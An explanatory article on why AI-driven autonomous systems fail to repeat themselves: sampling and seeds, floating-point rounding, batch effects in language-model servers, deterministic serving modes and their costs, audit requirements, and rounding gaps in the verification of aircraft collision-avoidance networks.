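# Sources of nondeterminism and non-reproducibility in AI-driven autonomous systems

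## What it means for a system to repeat itself, and where variation enters

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it, with at most a person supervising. Examples include driver-assistance software, aircraft collision-avoidance units, factory robots and automatic power-grid controllers. A growing number use neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from hand-written rules, to make some of these choices. Engineers test such machines by running them, and accident investigators try to establish what a machine did by running it again. Both practices assume that a second run will resemble the first, but often it does not. Nondeterminism means that the same conditions can lead to different behaviours. Non-reproducibility is the practical problem of being unable to get an earlier result again. Either can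 occur without the other, since a fully deterministic machine can be impossible to rerun and a machine that draws random numbers can repeat itself exactly.

### One car, ten runs, two outcomes

In March 2020, Bauchwitz and Cummings of Duke University tested three 2018 Tesla Model 3s, chosen through a car-sharing service, by having each driven ten times towards the same obstacle on a closed track in North Carolina (*Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, 2020). Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and holds speed under a driver's supervision, took over at 25 miles per hour. A yellow line then marked a lane shift, and seven traffic cones blocked the old lane. The same person drove every run, and before each one parked, got out and locked the car so that it always started from an inactive state. The first car avoided the cones in all ten runs but sounded an alarm to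 the driver in only six.

If a car warns its driver on one pass but not on the next, one possible reason is that a step in its software chooses randomly among options.

Another possible explanation is an unrecorded difference in the input. Bauchwitz and Cummings looked for one by measuring the brightness of the sky in each run. After allowing for the angle of the sun, they found no sign that brightness was related to the alarm. But they measured brightness with their own dashboard camera. The car's software used images from the car's cameras, and an outside tester has no copy of those images.

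The runs may also have differed in some tiny way that then grew. The driver might have engaged Autopilot with the car a few centimetres further left, which shifted the view of the cones and left some internal score just under the alarm threshold instead of just over it.

Finally, the system itself may have changed between runs. This is unlikely during ten runs on one track day, but it is a serious possibility over longer periods because Tesla updates its cars' software over the air. *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (2025) reports 148 tests of collision warning and automatic braking on five cars over four calendar years. If a car brakes in the last year of such a series but did not in the first, the reason may be new software rather than a difference in the road.

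These explanations look alike from outside the car. AMCI Testing (2024), an independent automotive research firm, drove more than 1,000 miles with Tesla's later Full Self-Driving software and found the same pattern: the car would handle a stretch of road many times and then fail on it. The firm's director suggested that the cause might be a shortage of computing power, a buffering delay or some small detail of the surroundings, but said "it's impossible to know". The software has improved a good deal since. *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) reports that AMCI's newest 1,000-mile evaluation found good vehicle control, along with route-planning mistakes and occasional glitches. As glitches become rarer, they are harder to reproduce on a second drive.

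### Repeatable, reproducible, statistically reproducible

"It does the same thing every time" can mean several things, and the Duke runs happen to pull them apart.

A result is *repeatable* if the same people, running the same system on the same setup, get it again within a stated tolerance. It is *reproducible* if other people get it on their own setup. The tolerance determines whether two results count as the same. For example, two drives whose steering angles differ by a tenth of a degree are the same for a road test but different in a bit-by-bit file comparison.

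The first and third cars avoided the cones in all ten runs, while the second car, of the same model and year, failed to avoid them in all ten. The result was perfectly repeatable for each car but not reproducible across cars, since three owners who each tested their own car would have disagreed. The alarm results varied between runs in every car, but the alarm counts of six, three and seven out of ten were close enough that Bauchwitz and Cummings found no significant difference between the cars (p = 0.18). This is consistent with the alarm being *statistically reproducible*, meaning that single runs differ while rates and averages over many runs agree. The evidence is weak, however, because a test of this kind with ten runs per car can easily miss a real difference as large as three versus seven out of ten.

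Manufacturers of learned driving systems now tend to argue from statistical reproducibility. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence assembled for European approval, includes fixed routes in six cities that its test drivers repeated between June and November 2025, the Barcelona route 184 times. Nobody expected those drives to match. Tesla scored each encounter with a crossing, traffic light or roundabout as a pass if the safety driver did not have to step in, and it reports a pass rate of 98.9% over 6,974 roundabout tests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) makes the same point about software agents, components that take in information and issue decisions or messages that others act on, saying that their correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued". Such a rate helps a regulator decide about a fleet, but it is much less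 useful to someone who wants to know what went wrong in one of the roughly 77 roundabout tests that failed.

### Deterministic, given which inputs?

The remaining word, *deterministic*, applies to a system as modelled if the same starting state and the same listed inputs always give the same output. The qualification "as modelled" comes from Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies machines that couple computers to physical processes.

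Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, defines a deterministic model as one with exactly one behaviour, given its inputs. Lee argues that any definitive statement about a system, such as that it is stable, safe or deterministic, is really a statement about a model of that system. A computer chip, for example, has thermal noise and crystal defects, and a stray alpha particle can flip a stored bit. Yet engineers describe the chip with a deterministic model, synchronous digital logic, and the silicon follows that model billions of times a second for years. An engineer can measure how faithfully the silicon follows the model, and never needs to decide whether the silicon itself is "really" deterministic.

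On this view, whether a system is deterministic depends on what is listed as its inputs. Lee argues that we must decide whether the time at which data reaches a running program counts as an input before we can meaningfully ask whether the program is deterministic. If the car's inputs are only the track, the cones and a speed of 25 miles per hour, the car is nondeterministic, as ten runs show. If they also include the exact camera images, their timing, the contents of memory and the software version, the same car may be deterministic.

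*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a server that runs a large language model (LLM) for many users at once. The server gives the same outputs whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. A single user can still get different answers to the same request, because other users' requests affect the arithmetic. Whether the server is deterministic therefore depends on whether its inputs are taken to be everyone's requests, as its owner might see it, or only one user's, as a customer might.

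Physics does not establish that determinism is a property of the machine itself. Lee considers three billiard balls in a line, with the outer two moving toward the middle one, which is at rest. If one outer ball arrives slightly before the other, Newton's laws give a single outcome. If both arrive at the same instant and the masses differ, more than one outcome satisfies the laws, and the result of shrinking the gap between arrivals toward zero depends on which ball arrives first. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, adds that one must also fix an observer by specifying what counts as the behaviour. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) makes a compatible point by building both a deterministic and a probabilistic model of one physical system and leaving the choice to the modeller. According to *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026), Lee's forthcoming book extends the argument to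 programs whose parts run at the same time, where nondeterminism comes from modelling choices and is not an inevitable result of concurrency.

This partly reduces a practical problem to bookkeeping, which helps because it replaces the question "is the car deterministic?" with "what would we have to record?" But the list cannot always be made complete, and no choice of model can recover an input that no one logged. Lee grants that a nondeterministic model is the only reasonable option where unknown or unknowable facts are central, and gives the example of internet traffic, which depends on what people decide to do. The behavior of other drivers is surely another example.

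Lee also suggested, in the 2024 talk *Certainty or Intelligence*, that certainty and intelligence may be fundamentally incompatible, because good performance in complex surroundings appears to need AI, and mathematical certainty is hard to obtain for AI. Even so, a trained neural network in use is normally a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and similar operations, with no internal randomness. When the output looks random, the randomness has usually been introduced after those operations.

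### Sampling, temperature and seeds

It comes in when the software turns scores into a choice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a customer-service agent built on a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their simplified example the model has four options for its next step and gives each a score z: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

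`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)`

The exponential function, exp, makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. With T = 1, the four exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to roughly 19.1. The probability of looking up the order is therefore 12.18/19.1, or about 0.637.

T is the *temperature*. A low value concentrates the probability on the top option and a high value spreads it out, but the scores stay the same. The last column below is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent runs make the same choice.

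| T | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

*Sampling* means choosing an output at random according to these probabilities. The program lays them end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number from that line, and takes the option whose stretch contains it. At T = 1, the system looks up the order if the number is 0.5 and escalates the case if it is 0.7. *Greedy decoding* skips the draw and always takes the most probable option. Sampling gets closer to this behaviour as T approaches zero. The formula divides by T, so T cannot be zero, and software that offers a "temperature 0" setting usually switches to greedy decoding or something close to it.

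A *policy*, the rule that turns what a machine senses into an action such as braking or steering, can also use sampling as its final step. Marketing or regulatory language may not be enough to tell whether a given machine does so. For example, Tesla tells European regulators that its driving trajectory rests on "continuous probabilistic optimization", but a program could calculate probabilities for a thousand trajectories and always choose the best one, without any random draws.

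Sampling also need not prevent a system from repeating itself, because computers normally take their "random" numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that produces a long, irregular-looking stream of numbers from a starting value, the *seed*. Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights, input, code and seed. They calculate the same probabilities, draw the same number and so pick the same token. Each copy then appends that token to its input, and both generators advance by one draw, so the copies still match and will pick the same token at the next step too. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that runs two copies of GPT-2, a small older language model, in this way on an ordinary processor.

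The seed fixes only the sequence of random draws. If the probability of looking up the order falls from 0.637 to 0.636, a draw of 0.6365 now selects a different action. If one run uses an extra random number, every later draw in that run is shifted by one. A seed also cannot keep a web page or a traffic light from changing. Greedy decoding is sensitive to small changes too, because when two options are nearly tied, a minute change in the scores can swap them. Where would such a change come from if the network and its input are the same?

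### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. One format can therefore hold both very large and very small values, but it introduces *rounding error*, the difference between an exact number and the nearest one the computer can store. Thinking Machines illustrates this with an imaginary machine that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which the machine stores as 1250.

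Real machines keep more digits, but the effect is the same, and it breaks a rule that everyone learns at school:

`(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0`

`0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1`

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Standard double-precision format holds about sixteen significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 leaves it unchanged, and the subtraction then gives zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines also added eight numbers, four values and their negatives, in 10,000 shuffled orders. The exact sum is zero, but the computer returned 102 different totals.

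Rounding is deterministic, so the same additions in the same order on the same hardware and software give the same result. When the essay's test program multiplied one pair of large matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor, every result matched to the last bit. Results can vary when the order changes, for instance when a server splits a long sum differently because it is handling more requests at once. Lee similarly argues that a simulator that approximates the equations of motion with rounded numbers is a different model from the equations but is still deterministic.

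The differences are also extremely small, with all 102 totals within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. They matter only where something later is *sensitive*, meaning that a small change in input or state greatly changes the behaviour that follows. This can happen, for example, when two actions are nearly tied.

### Once round the loop

A car or a robot does all this repeatedly in a *closed loop*, where its actions change what it senses next. Hydari and Iqbal sort the places where variation can enter an agent's loop into layers and give a way to hold each one constant.

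| Layer | What varies | What would hold it still |
|---|---|---|
| State and context | The input that the model actually receives | Saving and replaying the assembled input |
| Model computation and serving | Order of arithmetic, precision, model version | Partial control on one's own hardware; a seed does not help |
| Decoding | The random draw | The same model, input, decoder and generator state |
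| Parsing and orchestration | Time-outs, retries, fallback rules | The same software, rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | What comes back after an action | Recorded or simulated responses |
| Consequence | The outcome that people care about | Nothing directly; one can trace it and measure it over many runs |

The layers were described with office software in mind, but they apply fairly well to a car. At 25 miles per hour a car covers about 11 metres in a second, so a camera frame taken a twentieth of a second later shows the cones from half a metre closer. The software combines that frame with what it has kept from earlier frames to form the context. The network then calculates its scores, which vary slightly with rounding because of the order in which it adds numbers. A decoder picks an action, either by sampling or by taking the top score. This choice is sent as a message to another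 program, which may reject it as late or out of bounds and use some other rule instead. A message can also be wrong even though it is on time and well formed, as when an agent on a power grid passes on a hallucinated value. Next a motor turns the steering, and friction and tyre wear affect how closely the wheels follow the command. The car ends up in a slightly different place from last time, so the next frame is different too. Whether the difference shrinks or grows on later rounds depends on the machine and its task.

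The environment layer is hard to apply to a moving car. An office agent that queries a database can receive a recorded answer instead of a live one, but a car cannot rely on recorded images. Once it steers differently from the original run, the images no longer match its position.

Tracing a difference to the layer where it arose requires records from inside the loop. Huo and colleagues note that developers who see an agent fail may be unable to tell whether the cause is a defect, chance in sampling, conditions in the environment or some mixture of these. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the assembled input, the raw output, the parsed action, the response and any retries at every step, because the final result alone often doesn't show where runs diverged. Bauchwitz and Cummings had video of the road, the driver and the console, which showed that the alarm varied but could not have shown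 why.

Even when each layer is well controlled, a long run can still be unlikely to repeat exactly. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and each step repeats with probability 0.95 if all the steps before it did. The whole run then repeats with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. At 40 steps, a length that Huo and colleagues say agents often exceed when they work on software issues, the probability falls to 0.13. For a 20-step run to repeat 95% of the time, each step would have to repeat with probability 0.9974. Most users don't need an identical run. For example, a car that drifts left and corrects itself still passes the cones. But an investigator who wants to see the original failure again may need all 20 steps to repeat.

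## Language model servers: different answers to the same prompt

An autonomous machine can leave some of its decisions to a language model on someone else's server. The controller sends a prompt and acts on the text it gets back. With greedy decoding, the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines tested this in September 2025.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

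The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. The other differences between the answers began at later tokens.

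Thinking Machines then replaced some of the server's arithmetic routines and ran the test again, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The model and the prompt had not changed, so the earlier differences must have come from how the server did its arithmetic.

### How other people's requests change a sum

The forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into scores, typically contains no atomic adds, so the common explanation that parallel threads cause the differing answers usually doesn't apply. In an atomic add, each core of a graphics processor (GPU) adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Some programs do this, including a routine common in training. In the forward pass, there are usually enough separate rows of numbers to give each core its own, and where several cores must share one sum, the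 software combines their partial sums in a set order. This is why the company's repeated matrix multiplication always gave the same result.

The amount of work the GPU receives at once varies. A server processes many users' requests together as a *batch*, adding new requests and removing finished ones between tokens. The batch size therefore depends on the load on the server and can change many times during a single answer.

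Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give a small example of what this does to a sum. Suppose a GPU with two cores has to add up the row a, b, c, d. If the row is alone in its batch, one core would sit idle, so the software splits the row. One core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and a last step adds the two results. If the batch holds four rows, both cores have whole rows to work on, and each adds its row from left to right. Now let the row be 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, on a machine that keeps three digits and rounds to the nearest:

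`Alone in the batch: (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101`

`With three others: ((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100`

The user of the first row gets 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy one.

Thinking Machines showed the same effect on a real GPU by multiplying one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference was this large because the test used products of up to a million that mostly cancel, and it was identical on every run of the script. Servers that run on CPUs also change how they sum numbers depending on the batch.

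### From a rounding error to a different word

Language models commonly run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format that stores only 7 binary digits after the leading one. That gives 2⁷ = 128 equal steps between 16 and 32, so neighbouring numbers in that range are 16/128 = 0.125 apart. Suppose two candidate words have scores of 20.10 and 20.08 before rounding. Both round to 20.125, so greedy decoding breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as taking the word that comes first in the vocabulary. Suppose that rule selects the first word. On a busier server, a sum earlier in the network comes out slightly differently, and the first word's score is 20.06 before rounding. This is below 20.0625, the halfway point between 20.0 and 20.125, so it rounds down to 20.0 and greedy decoding selects the second word.

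Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, report a case in which two runs on the same question favored different words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Under the softmax formula at T = 1, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores. The gap was ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, in the first run and almost zero in the second. Because 0.125 is one BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32, a single rounding step seems to have determined which word the model wrote.

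After the changed word, the model is continuing a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, first one at a time and then at six requests per second. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and a few matched for all 512. But after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

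A model's wording can change without changing its final answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B on 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding. Changing the load changed the wording on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Overall accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point. Accuracy was therefore statistically reproducible, but the final answer to about one problem in 40 depended on how busy the server was.

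### Fixing the order of addition

A *kernel* is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU. It is *batch-invariant* if it returns the same bits for a request regardless of what else is in the batch. Most operations in a language model process each number separately, so they are already batch-invariant. Thinking Machines had to deal with the operations that reduce many numbers to one.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which requires summing their squares. With a large batch, each core processes whole lists, but with a small batch, a fast kernel splits a list between idle cores, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version leaves those cores idle, which loses little time because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

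Matrix multiplication is harder to make independent of batch size. Kernels cut the result into tiles and hand each tile to a core, and when there are too few tiles to keep the cores busy, they also split the sums inside each tile. They may also switch to different hardware instructions, which add in a different order internally. Thinking Machines compiled one configuration, used it for every batch size, and reports losing about 20% of speed compared with Nvidia's own library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B and found a peak speed 63% lower, so the slowdown evidently depends a good deal on the matrix sizes.

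In attention, each new token uses stored values from all the tokens before it. There can be many thousands of them, so the kernel has to split the sum into pieces even for a single request. The usual method chooses the number of pieces to suit the load. For example, 1,000 stored tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 on one occasion and two of 500 on another. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, so the same 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. It also had to write new tokens into the store before summing. Otherwise, with blocks of 32, 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones would take up five blocks, three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, while the same 128 tokens processed together would take up four.

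To measure the slowdown, the company asked a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for 1,000 short answers. The ordinary server took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55, and a better attention kernel brought that down to 42.

### Changing the hardware

Batch-invariant kernels keep the arithmetic the same on one setup. In the NeurIPS paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues examined what happens when the setup changes. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size: two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

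The largest effect came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. In BF16 with greedy decoding, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 binary digits after the leading one, the standard deviation was zero. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the BF16 figure amounts to a little under three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, although more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The accuracy of the two models that do not write long reasoning varied by less than two points on AIME'24, probably because shorter answers offer fewer chances for a near tie.

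Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition to thread scheduling. Thinking Machines quotes that passage as an example of the explanation it rejects. The measurements don't depend on who is right, because changing the batch size or number of GPUs changes how the software divides a sum even if threads don't race each other.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before use. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Unlike a batch-invariant kernel, LayerCast still lets the order of additions vary, but the rounding errors are some 65,000 times smaller and so rarely change a word. This helps outsiders with different hardware, who cannot use a guarantee that holds on only one machine. The experiments did not include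 very large models.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Two open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, handle much of the world's serving of downloadable models, and both now have a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode within weeks of the Feynman experiment. In its hardest test, 50 trials produced up to 18 distinct outputs without the mode and one with it. The announcement recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and users must still switch it on, according to SGLang's current documentation. Users must also switch on vLLM's mode, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still describes as beta and warns may slow the server down.

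Several groups have since looked for methods with less overhead. LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, generates text with the fast, nondeterministic method, then recomputes short stretches in a fixed order and rolls back to the last matching token if the results differ. Only requests that need determinism require this extra computation. CoRun processes each prompt on its own, then pads every later step with dummy requests to keep the batch size constant. According to Detent, many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and results vary because software chooses among them based on the batch. Detent fixes the few values that determine this choice.

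| Measured by | What ran | Cost against ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 62% more time |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang's mode, for the sake of 1 request in 11 | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Batch-invariant kernels, one step for 32 requests | 88.4 ms instead of 19.4 ms |
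| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | CoRun, same step | 32.6 ms instead of 19.4 ms |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |

These figures come from different models, machines and loads, so they don't show a trend. The 10.3 comes from a run in which requests arrived faster than the server could process them. Detent's low figures depend on tuning it for the expected traffic, and one test took 4.17 times as long with settings meant for other traffic. Still, a slowdown of a few per cent now looks achievable. Slowdowns matter for a controller because a late reply may trigger a time-out and a fallback rule. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, a 100-token reply would take about 1.9 seconds in ordinary mode, 8.8 with batch-invariant kernels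 and 3.3 with CoRun.

Even a server's deterministic mode can produce mismatched results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention kernels. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations passed every comparison. The fourth, which used SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text the server had generated token by token and the same text read in as a prompt. On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, all four combinations failed in every category of test. However, Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. Their own server, Vosti, comes with machine-checked proofs and passed all 5,488 comparisons, but runs slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

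Changing the number of GPUs that share a model can also change its output, even with batch-invariant kernels. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this problem.

Customers of commercial services have less control over reproducibility. OpenAI tells developers that outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and the "system fingerprint" (a label for the server's configuration) all match. The configuration may change a few times a year. According to a developer's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, one of OpenAI's interfaces now marks the seed as deprecated and another has no such setting. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that answers, especially long ones, still commonly vary when the seed and fingerprint match. Anthropic stated in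 its 2025 reference that even temperature 0 would not make results fully deterministic. For its current model, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic instructs callers to omit the temperature, and some values return an error.

### Repeatable mistakes

A deterministic server can give the same wrong answer every time. Qin and colleagues concede that a server could satisfy their definition of determinism while producing text that the model should never have produced. In the maths test, SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.63% at every load with Qwen3-30B, so it got the same 84 problems wrong each time. The ordinary mode scored about the same.

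Deterministic serving makes failures easier to investigate, because an engineer can repeat an error at will, change one thing and see whether the error goes away. But it also hides how close a decision was. An ordinary server, asked often enough, would have written both "know" and "have", and a tester could have seen from the variation that the model scored the two words almost equally. A deterministic server writes the same word every time, but the model is as sensitive as before, and a reworded prompt or a sensor reading that differs in its last digit may still change the output. Testers who switch to deterministic serving would do well to vary the prompts on purpose.

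### What an auditor would need

Suppose a controller asked a hosted model whether to close a valve, got a bad answer and acted on it. Xin and colleagues write an answer y as a function of everything it depends on:

`y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)`

| Input | What it covers | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| x | The full prompt, with system instructions, earlier messages and any readings pasted in | The controller's operator, if the software logged it |
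| s | The sampling seed, and with it the temperature and similar settings | The operator, if the service accepts them |
| M | The model's weights and code | The vendor |
| D | The serving software and its build, the type and number of GPUs | The vendor |
| T | The kernel settings that a system such as Detent keeps fixed | The vendor |
| B | The state of the batch: other requests, position, what was already in the cache | The vendor, perhaps only for a moment |

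On an ordinary server the auditor needs B for every token of the answer. The order of addition usually depends on the sizes of the other requests and not on their text, so a vendor could in principle log the sizes without keeping anyone's private messages. This does not work with some 8-bit number formats, which scale one request's numbers by a factor taken from the whole batch. On a batch-invariant server the auditor does not need B, and a vendor that has archived M, D and T can rerun the request and compare the result bit for bit. The rerun should generate the answer token by token, as the original did, because the SGLang failure on Llama shows that feeding the logged answer back in as a prompt may not give the same scores.

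The operator's log may also be missing some of the text the model generated. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model always reasons before it answers, and by default the service returns the reasoning as an empty field. The visible answer depends on the reasoning, so a rerun that produces different reasoning can give a different answer.

Without the vendor's help, the auditor can establish what the controller received if someone logged it, and can resend the same prompt many times while the vendor still serves that model. Resending the prompt gives a rate of bad answers under the current load and configuration, but may not reproduce the original answer. In the Feynman test, 8 of 1,000 answers contained "New York City". If the load stayed similar and each try were independent, an auditor who sent that prompt another 100 times would have a 45% chance of never seeing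 such an answer.

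## Aircraft collision avoidance: networks proved safe in exact arithmetic and run in rounded arithmetic

A collision-avoidance computer on an aircraft doesn't have to share its processor with other customers' requests, as a server does. It can run a small network, add numbers in the same order every time and take the best-scoring action without sampling. The network may be small enough for engineers to prove in advance how it will behave over a whole range of inputs. But such a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds the results of its calculations.

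### A large table and 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is the version of Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it gives its own aircraft one of five advisories about another aircraft, called the intruder: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. It bases this choice on seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to its own, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous advisory.

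The designers calculated a score for every advisory at 120 million combinations of these inputs. In flight, ACAS Xu looks up the nearest combination and takes the advisory with the best score. The 600 million scores fill more than 2 GB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) says that this is too large for certified avionics, where something under 120 MB would fit, and that certifying newer hardware is slow and expensive.

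Julian and colleagues had therefore proposed in 2016 to train a neural network to imitate the table. A single network needed 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size, but took 50 times as long as a lookup. Julian and colleagues then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until loss of separation (nine values), so only one small network runs for each situation. In the version that other researchers have studied most, each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,305 weights and biases. The 45 networks have about 599,000 in all, which also take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

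In 10 million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions was 1.472 per 10,000 encounters with the table and 1.451 with the final set of networks. The networks do not copy the table exactly, however. The original single network gave a different advisory at about 2% of the table's 120 million points.

The 45 networks were an early prototype. Researchers have long used them to test verification methods, which try to prove mathematically what a program will do, and *MUC-G4* (2025) still uses them as a benchmark.

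### What a verifier proves

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented the verifier that made these networks famous. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise:

`ReLU(x) = max(0, x)`

If we knew which of the two cases applied to each of the 300 hidden units, the whole network would reduce to a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, could then check whether any input in a given region breaks a given rule. Trying every combination of cases could mean solving 2³⁰⁰ such problems. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and then repairing the mismatch. It splits the problem into a unit's two cases only after repairing that unit five times. The search either finds a counterexample, which is an input that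 breaks the rule, or reaches a contradiction in every branch, which proves that no such input exists.

Under one of the rules, φ3, a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. The rule covers cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, its heading is almost opposite, and the two aircraft fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. Reluplex proved φ3 for all 42 networks to which it applied in just under eight hours. For another rule, φ8, it found a counterexample, which confirmed a fault already suspected from simulations.

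φ3 is a modest rule, though. At those speeds the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. The proof shows that the network gives a sensible answer at that moment. It doesn't show that the aircraft miss each other.

The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but the Reluplex software calculated in double precision because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error passed one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these checks raise confidence but that this "does not guarantee soundness", meaning the tool could in principle report that a false rule had been proved.

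Rounding can therefore enter twice, in the verifier's search and in the program that runs on the aircraft. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) illustrates the effect on the program with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign's output never falls as its input rises in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic, so a verifier that relied on this property would be making a false assumption about the running code.

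### Five programs for one network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such gaps could make a verifier's result wrong. They used two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs, and a verifier called MIPVerify, which was meant to prove that no change to the pixels within a small limit would alter the network's classification.

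For each of 32 images per classifier, they adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove this. They then changed the worst permitted image's pixels by tiny random amounts, looking for a version that the running network would classify differently. They did this for five ways of computing the network's convolutions, the weighted sums taken as a small filter slides across the image. All five come with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and are mathematically equivalent.

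| Routine | Digits, of 32 | Photographs, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd (faster, less accurate) | 7 | 25 |

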